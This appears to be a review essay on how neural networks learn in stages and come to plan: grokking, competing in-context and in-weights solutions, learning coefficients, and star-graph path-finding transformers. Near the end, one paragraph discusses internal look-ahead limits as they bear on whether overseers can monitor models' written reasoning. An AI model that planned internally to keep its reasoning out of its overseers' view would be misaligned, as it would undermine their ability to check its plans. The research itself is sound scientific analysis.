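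Training slows down near a saddle point because the slopes there are small. Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and each step changes them by a tenth of the slope. The output takes about 37 steps to reach 10% of its correct value, but only about 22 more to reach 90%. If the weights start at 0.001, the rise looks almost the same but begins about 24 steps later. Random starting weights can therefore make an apparent discovery come at quite different times in two runs of the same program.

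Boyd-Meredith and colleagues used this idea to explain how mice learn a task in stages. The mice ran along a virtual corridor with a near zone and a far zone. On each trial, licking a spout produced a reward in only one of the zones, and a pattern on the wall at the start indicated which. The mice first licked everywhere, then mainly in the two zones. Later they stopped licking in the far zone if they had already got the reward in the near one. Finally, they used the pattern to decide whether to lick in the near zone.

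A two-layer network trained by gradient descent went through the same four stages as the mice, although no part of it represents a hypothesis or selects a strategy. The network computes the probability of licking at each position, and training favours licks whose reward outweighs their penalty. The four stages are therefore not enough to show that the mice were testing one hypothesis after another.

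To find out when the network approached a saddle point, the researchers measured the size of the gradient,

Q = ½|∇L|²,

which is half the sum of the squared slopes for all the weights. Q fell as the network approached each flat region and rose as it left, around the times when its licking changed. The loss also levelled off at these times, but less clearly. Since Q also approaches zero at a finished solution, a low value alone doesn't identify a saddle point.

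Boyd-Meredith and colleagues also propose a way to find saddle points directly. A program minimises Q instead of the loss, so it settles where the gradient is zero. The curvature of the loss there shows whether the point is a saddle or a solution. In the two-weight example, this method found the saddle at (0, 0) from nearby starting points, while ordinary training found a solution from any starting point. The researchers have demonstrated the method only on that example and plan to apply it to the network that learned the mouse task.

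The network's stages also depended on the inputs the researchers chose. Licking everywhere required a constant input, the intermediate behaviour required the positions of the zones and a memory of any reward, and expert performance required a lasting signal of the wall pattern. The result is good evidence that learning in stages doesn't require hypothesis testing, but it can't show that the mice weren't testing hypotheses.

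### Sudden insight in some runs but not others

Some people discover a better method abruptly, after a long delay, while others given the same task never find it. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 people with 99 very small networks on a task that produces this pattern. The participants saw a cloud of moving, coloured dots and pressed one of two keys. At first, only the direction of movement indicated the correct key, and on some trials it was hard to see. Later the colour began to indicate the correct key too, but the participants were not told.

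The researchers tracked accuracy on the hardest trials and fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's record. They counted a change as sudden only if the curve was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, after an average of 130 trials. Most of the 49 also reported using colour. Forty-six of the networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials.

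Each network has two inputs, one for motion and one for colour. It multiplies each input by a weight and by a second adjustable number, called a gate, and adds the results. Training includes random noise and *L1 regularisation*, a penalty that pushes the gates towards zero. A gate can open only if the benefit of using its input outweighs this penalty.

The study's settings show how this produces different outcomes. The typical size of the colour input is 0.22 and the penalty is 0.07. If motion leaves an error of 0.5, the pressure to open the colour gate is 0.22 × 0.5 × the colour weight. When colour first became useful, this weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the rest. The pressure is therefore 0.132 in the first group, which exceeds the penalty and is enough to open the gate, and 0.044 in the second, which is not. Noise can still change the outcome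 in either group.

Löwe and colleagues call the information in these weights "silent knowledge", because the closed gates keep it from affecting behaviour. To test its role, they gave a new set of networks the average weights of those that had switched. The share that made a sudden switch rose from 46% to 71%. However, colour had been random until they measured the weights, so the early differences came from accumulated noise, not from learning about colour. Once colour became useful, the networks began to learn about it within a few trials, still before their behaviour changed.

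The similarity between the proportions of people and networks that switched suddenly is less impressive than it looks, because the networks' proportion depends on the amount of noise in training. No network switched suddenly without noise, and all of them did with enough of it. Networks with a different penalty, or none, did better at the task overall but did not reproduce the human pattern of long delays and of switching in only some cases. Still, the study shows that a single learning rule can produce a sudden improvement in one run and none in another, so researchers studying planning can't treat differences between seeds alone as evidence that some networks found a new kind of procedure.

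### Telling a new procedure from the growth of an old one

Even a change as abrupt as the turn to recursion in the Tower of Hanoi may have gradual causes, so suddenness is a poor guide to whether a procedure is new. Testing problems of graded difficulty at closely spaced checkpoints would provide better evidence. If a network is only becoming more sensitive to distance, it should succeed first on large differences and later on small ones. Accuracy should improve on all of them together if the network has acquired a rule that applies whatever the size of the difference. Researchers also need problems on which the candidate procedures give different answers, like the 52 that separate multiplying from adding, because general accuracy can rise a long way without any change on those problems.

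Interventions could test whether the later mechanism already existed in a weaker form. Researchers could take a checkpoint from before the change and amplify the activations that seem to matter. If the later behaviour appears, training mainly had to strengthen an existing mechanism. If it doesn't, training may have had to build a new one, or the researchers may have amplified the wrong activations. They could also remove the new component from a checkpoint after the change. If the old behaviour returns intact, the network probably contains two procedures, as some transformers (the type of network behind most language models) do.

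A new procedure is not necessarily planning. A Sokoban network may suddenly solve many more levels because it has learned a better heuristic, so researchers would still have to test whether it predicts the consequences of its moves.

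## Competing solutions in small transformers

Children often keep using an old strategy for weeks after finding a better one, as the overlapping waves theory predicts. Small transformers can also maintain two solutions to one task for much of a training run. The most closely measured cases involve *in-context learning*, in which a network works out an answer from examples in its input, and *in-weights learning*, in which it recalls what training stored in its weights. None of these tasks requires planning, so they are evidence about how one solution replaces another in a network, but not about how planning begins.

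### Two ways to label a character

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contains two characters with their labels, followed by a third without a label. During training, the third is always the same character as one of the first two, usually in a different drawing. Each of the 12,800 characters keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either copy the label from the matching example or use the label it learned from earlier inputs.

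Both methods give the right answer in training, so the researchers tested checkpoints on inputs where the methods disagree. In the table, X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, while P and Q are other characters. The network has to label the final X.

| Input | Answer copied from the matching example | Answer from the trained label, if present |
|---|---|---|
| Training: X 24, Y 25, X | 24 | 24 |
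| New labels: X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | guess |
| No matching example: P 24, Q 31, X | guess | 24 |
| Flipped labels: X 25, Y 24, X | 25 | 24 |

A further test left the correct label out of the input. The networks barely beat chance, so they had learned to recall a character's label only when it was in the input. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network identifies which label in the input belonged to the character in training and copies it.

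In-context learning came first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the networks had both abilities, and when the labels were flipped, their answers shifted gradually from the copied label to the trained one. By the end of training, the hybrid had replaced in-context learning. This pattern looks much like a pair of overlapping waves, and training accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

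### Solutions that share a layer

A transformer moves information between positions in its input through *attention heads*. Each head copies a weighted mixture of the contents of all positions up to the current one. In the in-context solution, first-layer heads attach information about each example to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads, called *induction heads*, then copy the label whose attached information matches the final character.

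Singh and colleagues found that the hybrid uses almost the same second layer. They replaced the second half of the network at checkpoints throughout training with the second half from the end of the run. Except early in training, this hardly changed the behaviour. When they froze the first half at a given checkpoint and let the rest keep developing, behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. The researchers think these heads turn each label into a typical representation of its character, but they couldn't verify this directly.

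Sharing a layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all, even though the hybrid eventually replaced it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made very slow progress. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had finished learning the hybrid. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid also helped, but only if they took it after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed both. In the children's addition study, an intermediate strategy helped lead to the eventual one, but in these networks the eventual solution also helped the temporary one to form.

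Singh and colleagues captured this in a small model. If E₁ is the error of the in-context solution and E₂ the error of the hybrid, the loss is

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where a and d are the parts that belong to only one solution each. Both errors also depend on shared parts. Because the errors multiply, either solution can lower the loss. The last term penalises having both a and d, and μ makes the in-context solution slightly worse in the long run. In simulations, the in-context part was quicker to learn because it was smaller, but it faded as the hybrid formed.

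The model predicts that in-context learning will persist if μ is zero. To test this, the researchers removed a likely disadvantage of in-context learning by making the matching example the same drawing as the final character. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. This is good evidence for the account because the model's prediction led to the experiment.

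### Mixtures of four algorithms

A network may have more than two solutions. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, here usually ten, and a table gives the probability of each next state given the current one. Each training sequence came from one chain in a fixed collection of 4 to 2,048, and the network had to predict the next state.

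The researchers identified four algorithms for doing this:

| | Uses how often each state has occurred | Uses which state has followed which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the sequence alone | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |
| Identifies a chain from training and uses its stored table | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |

Two tests distinguish the algorithms. The first shuffles the sequence, which destroys information about which state followed which but not about how often each occurred, so it mainly disrupts the bigram algorithms. The second uses a chain that the network has never seen. If the network's predictions are closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains, it is retrieving.

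To measure the balance at each checkpoint, Park and colleagues found the weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions that came closest to the network's own. Suppose bigram inference gives the next state a probability of 0.6, bigram retrieval gives it 0.9, and the network gives it 0.7. A weight of two-thirds on inference and one-third on retrieval reproduces the network's answer. The researchers fitted one set of weights to many sequences, and the weighted average matched the network's predictions almost perfectly.

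With 64 chains, the network moved from unigram to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, it began to move slowly towards bigram retrieval. Retrieval works better on the training chains but worse on new ones, so performance on new chains rose and then fell. In a run with 128 chains, the balance changed several times while the training loss fell smoothly. Weights fitted only to the training chains still predicted the sudden changes in performance on new ones. More varied data favoured inference. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared.

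The resemblance to children is incomplete, because a child who knows two ways to add usually uses one of them on a given problem, while the network appears to blend its solutions within each prediction. If the network alternated, its predictions would match one algorithm on some sequences and another on others, and a fixed weighting of the algorithms would fit them badly, but the fit is close. An average over many trials could look the same in both cases, so researchers also need to examine individual inputs.

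A network's outputs can also fit the four algorithms well even if the network computes nothing like them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) addressed this by disabling the connections inside similar networks one at a time, and found a different pattern of connections behind each algorithm. When the network retrieves a chain, for example, its second layer averages information from across the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. The researchers took this summary from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table, which shows that it uses the summary. The output weights alone could not show this.

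Researchers can sometimes follow the competition directly in the weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reduces learning in a very simple two-layer transformer to four directions of change, three for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning.

### Trade-offs and races

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines why a network learns a general solution first and then abandons it for memorised answers. It uses rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best a learner can do under its constraints. In one of the paper's three tasks, a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. A memorising solution identifies which of the training urns the balls came from, while a generalising solution estimates the mixture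 of balls from the draws alone.

The memorising solution is usually more accurate on the training urns, but it's more complex because it has to store them. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that its advantage is

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower its average loss is, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. The numbers α and γ control how quickly evidence from training accumulates, and a third, β, sets how strongly complexity counts in C. The share of memorising in the network's predictions is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

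As an invented example, let C be 4 and α be 0.5, and suppose the first term is 2 after 1,000 steps. Then η is −2, and memorising has a 12% share. After 4,000 steps the first term is 4, so the two solutions have equal shares. After 16,000 steps it is 8, and memorising has a 98% share. More varied training data raises C, which delays the switch.

The researchers estimated each solution's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. They fitted α, β and γ to a subset of training conditions, and the equation also predicted behaviour in conditions outside that subset. Across many versions of the regression task, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

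This is impressive for an equation with three adjustable numbers, but Wurgaft and colleagues point out that compressed program length is only a rough guide to how hard a solution is for a transformer. Their tests also cover tasks where two solutions explain nearly everything. And the equation makes the same prediction for every seed, whereas Gibson and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the seed. They trained 64 networks on the same set of 94 Markov chains. Some switched early to bigram inference and others still had not after 50,000 steps, with few in between.

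Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two internal circuits,

p = θp₁ + (1 − θ)p₂.

Training raises θ if the first circuit is predicting better. It also scales the corrections to each circuit's weights by that circuit's share of the mixture. If θ is 0.8, the first circuit's corrections are four times as large as the second's, other things being equal. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have been better. In line with this, slowing the circuit for bigram inference roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to win. Labelling each sequence with its chain, which helped the network memorise, raised that number about tenfold.

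The two accounts can both be partly right. A trade-off between loss and complexity describes the typical course of training well, but near a boundary the speed of learning matters too. The accounts disagree about very varied data. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, the network can't store enough of them to memorise, so it keeps generalising indefinitely. Wurgaft and colleagues see a slow drift towards memorising even when diversity is high. The disagreement is hard to settle because a very slow drift is hard to distinguish from no drift in a finite training run.

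### Progress that test accuracy hides

In these tasks, memorising displaces a general solution. The opposite happens in *grokking*, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In this arithmetic, sums wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

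Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents numbers as angles on a circle, and adds a and b by combining their rotations. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network does this for five values of k and adds the results, so the scores reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

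This gave the researchers two ways to look for the solution in earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when they keep only the five frequencies that the finished network uses. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training pairs when they remove those five and keep everything else. If the network has only memorised, removing them should do little harm. Three phases emerged:

- *Memorisation*, up to epoch 1,400. The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
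- *Circuit formation*, from 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rose, so success on the training pairs depended increasingly on the circular method. Ordinary training and test loss stayed flat.
- *Cleanup*, from 9,400 to 14,000. The memorised solution faded, and test accuracy jumped.

A researcher relying on test accuracy would therefore date the new solution thousands of epochs too late. The two solutions coexisted for most of that time, and test accuracy jumped after the new one had formed, while a penalty on large weights was removing the old one. Nanda and colleagues found that networks didn't grok this task without such a penalty or another form of regularisation.

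Children who used the arithmetic shortcut before reporting it showed a similar delay, but their solution times revealed the shortcut during the study. Restricted and excluded loss, by contrast, depend on frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that these measures are specific to one task and can't predict when the jump will come. To detect a new solution as it forms, researchers need either a good guess about what it will be or a method that detects change without such a guess.

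### Finding stages with a hidden Markov model

One such method fits a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a system moving among a few unseen states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, summarise each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the average and overall size of the weights. The program then groups checkpoints into states and estimates how likely each state is to follow another, which gives a map of the routes that different runs take. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applies the method to modular addition and finds three states that roughly match memorising, generalising and settling down, although the loss is not one of the program's inputs.

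Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds on modular addition. Some went straight from the first state to the one with low loss, while slower runs passed through one or two others, called *detour states*. The time a run spent in each state accounted for about 98% of the variation in how long it took to succeed, though the researchers calculated this from finished runs rather than predicting it in advance. When they rescaled activations and used smaller batches of data, training was about 30 times faster and every run took the same route. Forks in the route can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the task. Larger networks may fork less often. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 training runs of language models, reports mostly maps without forks, except for two seeds of one model size.

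The method for interpreting people's clicks also inferred a hidden sequence of states, but its states were strategies the researchers defined in advance. Here a state is only a cluster of similar weight statistics. On modular addition, the overall size of the weights fell moderately when the fastest runs left the first state, and fell by less or more in slower runs. These statistics are not enough to tell that the network is learning to add by rotation.

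### Finding stages with the local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as

V ≈ cε^λ,

where λ is the coefficient and c is a constant. With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below 0.0001 only if w is within 0.01 of zero. With a loss of w⁴, w can be up to 0.1 away. The coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. A lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more without harm, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution. For a real network, they estimate it by making small random changes around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

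Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a small language model and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which word or word fragment tends to follow which in the first stage, and common phrases in the second. In the third and fourth, it formed the two parts of an induction circuit, which uses the same kinds of heads as the character task. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage, or in the last of the five stages of a second network, which learned regression.

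They used separate measurements, chosen for each task, to identify what happened in the other stages. Important changes also happened within stages. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was measurable in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce a boundary, so a model may still learn a new procedure during a run with no boundary.

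The coefficient can help explain why one solution replaces another. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used it to study networks that first learn a general method of regression and then specialise in their training tasks. Their results support a trade-off between loss and complexity like the one Wurgaft and colleagues propose, with complexity measured in the network itself. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that in modular addition the coefficient, calculated from training pairs alone, closely tracked the loss on new pairs. It could therefore be useful when good test data are scarce. But Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether there is a causal link between changes in the coefficient and changes in what a network does.

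Even the direction of a change in the coefficient is ambiguous. During grokking, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to succeed on new pairs, but in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues found that it rose with success. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent at first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. The coefficient rose sharply at each change.

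The last of these changes might be the start of planning, or a heuristic such as "step towards the cheese" could have produced it. To find out which, researchers could put the cheese behind a wall, in layouts the agent had not met in training. An agent with only that heuristic would get stuck against the wall, whereas one that could plan might find a way round.

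## Path-finding transformers that discover look-ahead

An agent looking for cheese on a grid can do well with a simple heuristic, but simple heuristics do no better than guessing on the star graph, a path-finding puzzle that researchers built. A network that beats chance on new star graphs must therefore be working out more than the next step.

### A puzzle that defeats simple heuristics

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. In a star graph, several branches of equal length run outwards from a central source. This one has three branches of three nodes each, and the source is node 7:

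- 7 – 2 – 9 – 4
- 7 – 5 – 1 – 8
- 7 – 3 – 6 – 0

The network receives a shuffled list of links, such as 1–8, 7–3, 9–2, 6–0, 7–5, 4–9, 5–1, 3–6, 7–2, followed by the source and a target at the end of one branch. If the target is 8, the correct answer is 5, the first node on the way there.

The links at the source narrow the answer to 2, 5 or 3. The link at the target shows only that 8 is next to 1. A network that uses only these links can't connect the two ends, so it can only guess. The numbers are random and the branches have the same shape, so there are no other clues. To beat chance, the network must trace the right branch from end to end, or trace other branches and rule them out.

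The path is easiest to find by working backwards. From node 8, the only step is to node 1, and from there to node 5, which is next to the source. This is look-ahead but not search, because the network never compares alternatives.

### From naming a neighbour to tracing a branch

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers on this puzzle. Each network's graphs all had the same number of branches, k, and the same depth, m, which is the number of nodes on each branch. The network had to name the first node immediately, and they trained it only on that answer. They left out depth two, where the answer is the target's neighbour.

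Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so they adjusted accuracy for chance:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With three branches, an accuracy of two-thirds gives a skill of 0.5. If a network traced the branch correctly on some graphs and guessed among the source's neighbours on the rest, its skill would equal the share of graphs it traced.

The networks typically learned in two stages. First they learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives an accuracy of 1/k, where k is the number of branches. At depth three, with two to five branches, accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. At depth four it never rose above chance. Error on the training graphs kept falling while error on new graphs rose, because the networks were memorising the training graphs. With ten branches, they didn't complete the first stage. Adding layers or attention heads, or making the layers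 wider, did not help them get past depth three.

Xu and colleagues also tested large language models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned most of these models by training them further on the puzzle. They couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so they showed it three solved examples before each question.

| System | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|
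| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples | 7 |
| Models fine-tuned at depth 5, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |

These limits are less precise than they look. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. A firm depth limit is unlikely to produce such an irregular pattern, so chance in individual training runs probably played a part. The 32B models were also trained on only 2,000 graphs and GPT-4o on 100, compared with 10,000 for the smaller Qwen models. Xu and colleagues think more data alone is unlikely to remove the limit, but they can't rule out that more data would raise it.

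### Looking for backtracking in attention

To find out how the small transformers solved the puzzle, Xu and colleagues measured attention from the last position in the input, where the network produces its answer. Their *backtracking ratio* is

attention to links on the correct branch / attention to all links,

added up over the layers. If attention is spread evenly, the ratio is 1/k. In the failed runs at depth four it was almost exactly that, for example 0.34 with three branches and 0.20 with five. In the successful runs with three to five branches, it was well above 1/k. With four and five branches, the earlier layers attended to the target and later ones to nodes closer to the source, as backward tracing would require.

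The successful network with two branches had a ratio of only 0.50. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch forwards and chose the other if the first didn't reach the target. A low ratio therefore doesn't rule out look-ahead. The ratio also misses any tracing at other positions in the input, and a high ratio doesn't prove that the network uses the information it attends to.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

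Xu and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned directly at depth six, seven or eight never beat chance, but some models fine-tuned at depth five did beat chance at those depths. They therefore distinguish between discovering a strategy through training and executing it once found. The models trained directly at depth six failed because they did not discover the strategy, even though models that had learned it on shallower graphs could partly execute it at that depth.

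Experiments that taught the strategy support this distinction. When training included the whole backward path as written steps, the language models learned in about 20 updates and solved graphs of depth 20. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write the path, then removed the written steps one by one until only the answer remained. With two branches, it could then trace six steps internally, twice as many as it had learned to trace unaided. With three or more branches, it could do so only at depth three, so the small network also had trouble executing the strategy.

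Models tested beyond their training depth often output a node that was on the right branch but not next to the source. This accounted for 95% of the errors made by Qwen 2.5-7B, which had learned the task at depth three but did not generalise to deeper graphs. A network that had learned to go back a fixed number of links would make the same mistakes, so the models that succeeded on deeper graphs must have learned a more flexible method.

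### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star-graph task and reported that networks failed to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to produce the whole path, one node at a time, and supplied the correct earlier nodes at each step. Once a network has received 5, it can look up a single link to find 1, and another to find 8. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Only the first node requires look-ahead, and the networks chose it no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the source as the first node, most networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target.

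Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count path length. Bachmann and Nagarajan include the source, so their length of five is a depth of four, where Xu and colleagues' small network also failed. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports poor results from training on whole paths even at length three, which is no deeper than the graphs the small network solved. Xu and colleagues trained only on the first node, so there were no later nodes where the cheat could work. The studies also differ in their networks and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the cheat.

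Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They generated more varied graphs, with the required look-ahead spread evenly from short to long, and trained a six-layer transformer to name the next node. It was nearly perfect on look-ahead of up to 20 steps. Another network, trained on up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

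To find out how the networks did this, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and observed the effects on later layers and on the answer. At each node's position, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. If node 1's set includes 3 and node 3's set includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to node 1's set. Combining sets can double the distance covered at each layer. The network follows many paths at once, so this is closer to search than backward tracing is. They found this procedure in the trained networks on almost all the examples they checked, but not in an untrained network.

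Training on problems of mixed depths helps because each extra step repeats an operation that the network has already learned. The network can learn a single lookup from one-step problems, and two-step problems require only one more. The woman who solved the Tower of Hanoi with one disk, then two, then three gave herself a similar series of problems.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tested this explanation on star graphs. Standard training on whole paths failed even with two branches and a depth of four, although the networks saw 100 million examples. Several changes each made the task learnable, such as mixing branch lengths or sometimes choosing a target partway along a branch. Both left the cheat available, so removing it isn't necessary if training also includes easier parts of the task. None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs.

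Frydenlund also questions whether star graphs test planning. In one experiment, the networks had to pair the first node of each branch with its last node. They identified both sets of nodes but usually couldn't match them up. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch, not choosing among branches. Results on star graphs are therefore good evidence about when a network starts linking several steps internally, but weak evidence about when it starts to evaluate alternatives.

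The dispute matters for safety because overseers can read reasoning that a model writes out. Xu and colleagues argue that a limit on internal look-ahead would make models write down complex plans. Their results support this only weakly, because Xu and colleagues deliberately trained each model on problems of a single depth. Ordinary training text probably contains both short and long problems, which is closer to the mixture Saparov and colleagues used. But Saparov and colleagues also found that training runs succeeded less often as graphs grew, and that larger networks did not learn the task more easily.

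### A search procedure whose learning can be proved

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used computer-checked proofs to show how a transformer learns depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. Their two-layer network writes down every node it visits, and training corrects every step. The work shows how a search procedure can develop during training, although this is not latent planning.

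Two attention heads determine which node the network chooses next. One steers it toward nodes that the search hasn't visited, and the other steers it back. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the first head's signal eventually grows like 2 log t and the second's like log t, where t is training time. The network therefore comes to go back only when no unvisited node is available.

Although both signals eventually grow smoothly, the network learns to handle different situations at very different times. In a test on 300 random graphs, it chose correctly in most situations from about t = 40, but took until about t = 20,000 to get the last exceptions right. In these exceptions, the current node also had a link back to the previous node, so both heads gave it some support.

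Suppose, for illustration, that an unvisited node scores 2 log t, using natural logarithms, and the previous node scores log t. The unvisited node wins once t exceeds 1. If an extra link adds 5 to the previous node's score, the unvisited node wins only when log t exceeds 5, at about t = 148. On a test of cases with the extra link, an observer would see what looked like a sudden discovery, as on the balance scale, although the network had been using the same procedure for some time.

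The proof depends on favourable conditions. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer in advance and trained the network on relabelled copies of one carefully chosen graph. They also constructed deeper networks that look ahead internally before each written step, by up to 1 + 2^(L−3) steps with L layers. Eight layers would give 33 steps, while Xu and colleagues' eight-layer network learned to look ahead three. The designs differ, and Ma and Sojoudi don't show that training would find their deeper networks, but the gap illustrates how much more look-ahead a transformer may be able to represent than it learns.

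### Whether the jump hides gradual preparation

Bachmann and Nagarajan give a reason to doubt that an abrupt rise in accuracy on star graphs would follow a long period of hidden progress like that seen in the networks that learned modular addition. If each step of tracing could use any of ten operations, a three-step procedure would be one of 1,000 combinations, and a five-step procedure one of 100,000. If even one step is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess, so the training signal doesn't favour the correct steps. Hubinger and colleagues similarly questioned whether gradient descent could build a search procedure from unfinished parts. The first stage may help, however, because naming a neighbour already requires the network to look up links that contain a given node.

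Other training methods do produce the parts in sequence. In one experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier nodes of the path, so the network had to work out every node from the graph alone. On graphs with five branches, a large GPT-2 model learned the later nodes first and worked back towards the source. The researchers could see this order because the network had to output every node. If a network trained only on the first node learned in the same order, its answers would not show it.

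Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, analysed a related method where the network predicts several upcoming nodes at once. In their two-layer model, the first layer learns to attend to the target. The second layer then learns to find the node before the target. The network can't choose the right node until both layers are ready, so its attention changes before its choices improve. When they trained the same model to predict only the next node, the early corrections pushed the first layer away from the target. But their proof assumes that the layers train one after the other, so it can't show when each part would form if both trained together.

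Xu and colleagues report the backtracking ratio only for finished networks. Measuring it in each layer at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether attention to the correct branch starts to rise before accuracy does. Probes could detect partial tracing more directly. In the example with target 8, a probe might find node 1 at an early checkpoint and node 5 only later. Researchers should also probe runs that fail at depth four, because if those networks trace part of the branch too, partial tracing doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the whole strategy.

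Another method, used in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), compares networks' internal states with the sets of nodes that forward and backward searches would reach at each step. If a network tracks such a set, problems with similar sets should produce similar activations. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing where the network stores each node, and they could repeat it across checkpoints.

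Researchers would still need to establish that the network is tracing paths step by step. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. The networks first learned paths with a single link, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of a standard step-by-step algorithm, although the simultaneous improvement looks like the discovery of a general search procedure. The networks seemed to place links in an internal map, where distances roughly matched those in the graph, and then move towards the target. A program based on this idea found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases.

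To help distinguish tracing from such a map, researchers could replace the activations that represent node 1 in the example with those that represent node 9. If the network is tracing backwards, its answer should change from 5 to 2. A small shift towards 2 before accuracy jumps would be good evidence that a weak form of backward tracing already existed.

Researchers could also fork the training run just before the jump into several runs that differ only in the order of their data. If nearly all of them jumped soon afterwards, most of the preparation would have happened before the fork. If the delays varied as widely as in runs started from scratch, the discovery would still have depended largely on chance.

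## A Sokoban network followed as planning emerges

Bush and colleagues probed a network at closely spaced checkpoints while it learned to play Sokoban, in the fullest study so far of planning emerging during training. Other researchers have since worked out much of how a similar network plans once trained. There is strong evidence that the trained networks plan, but it is harder to tell from the checkpoints when planning began.

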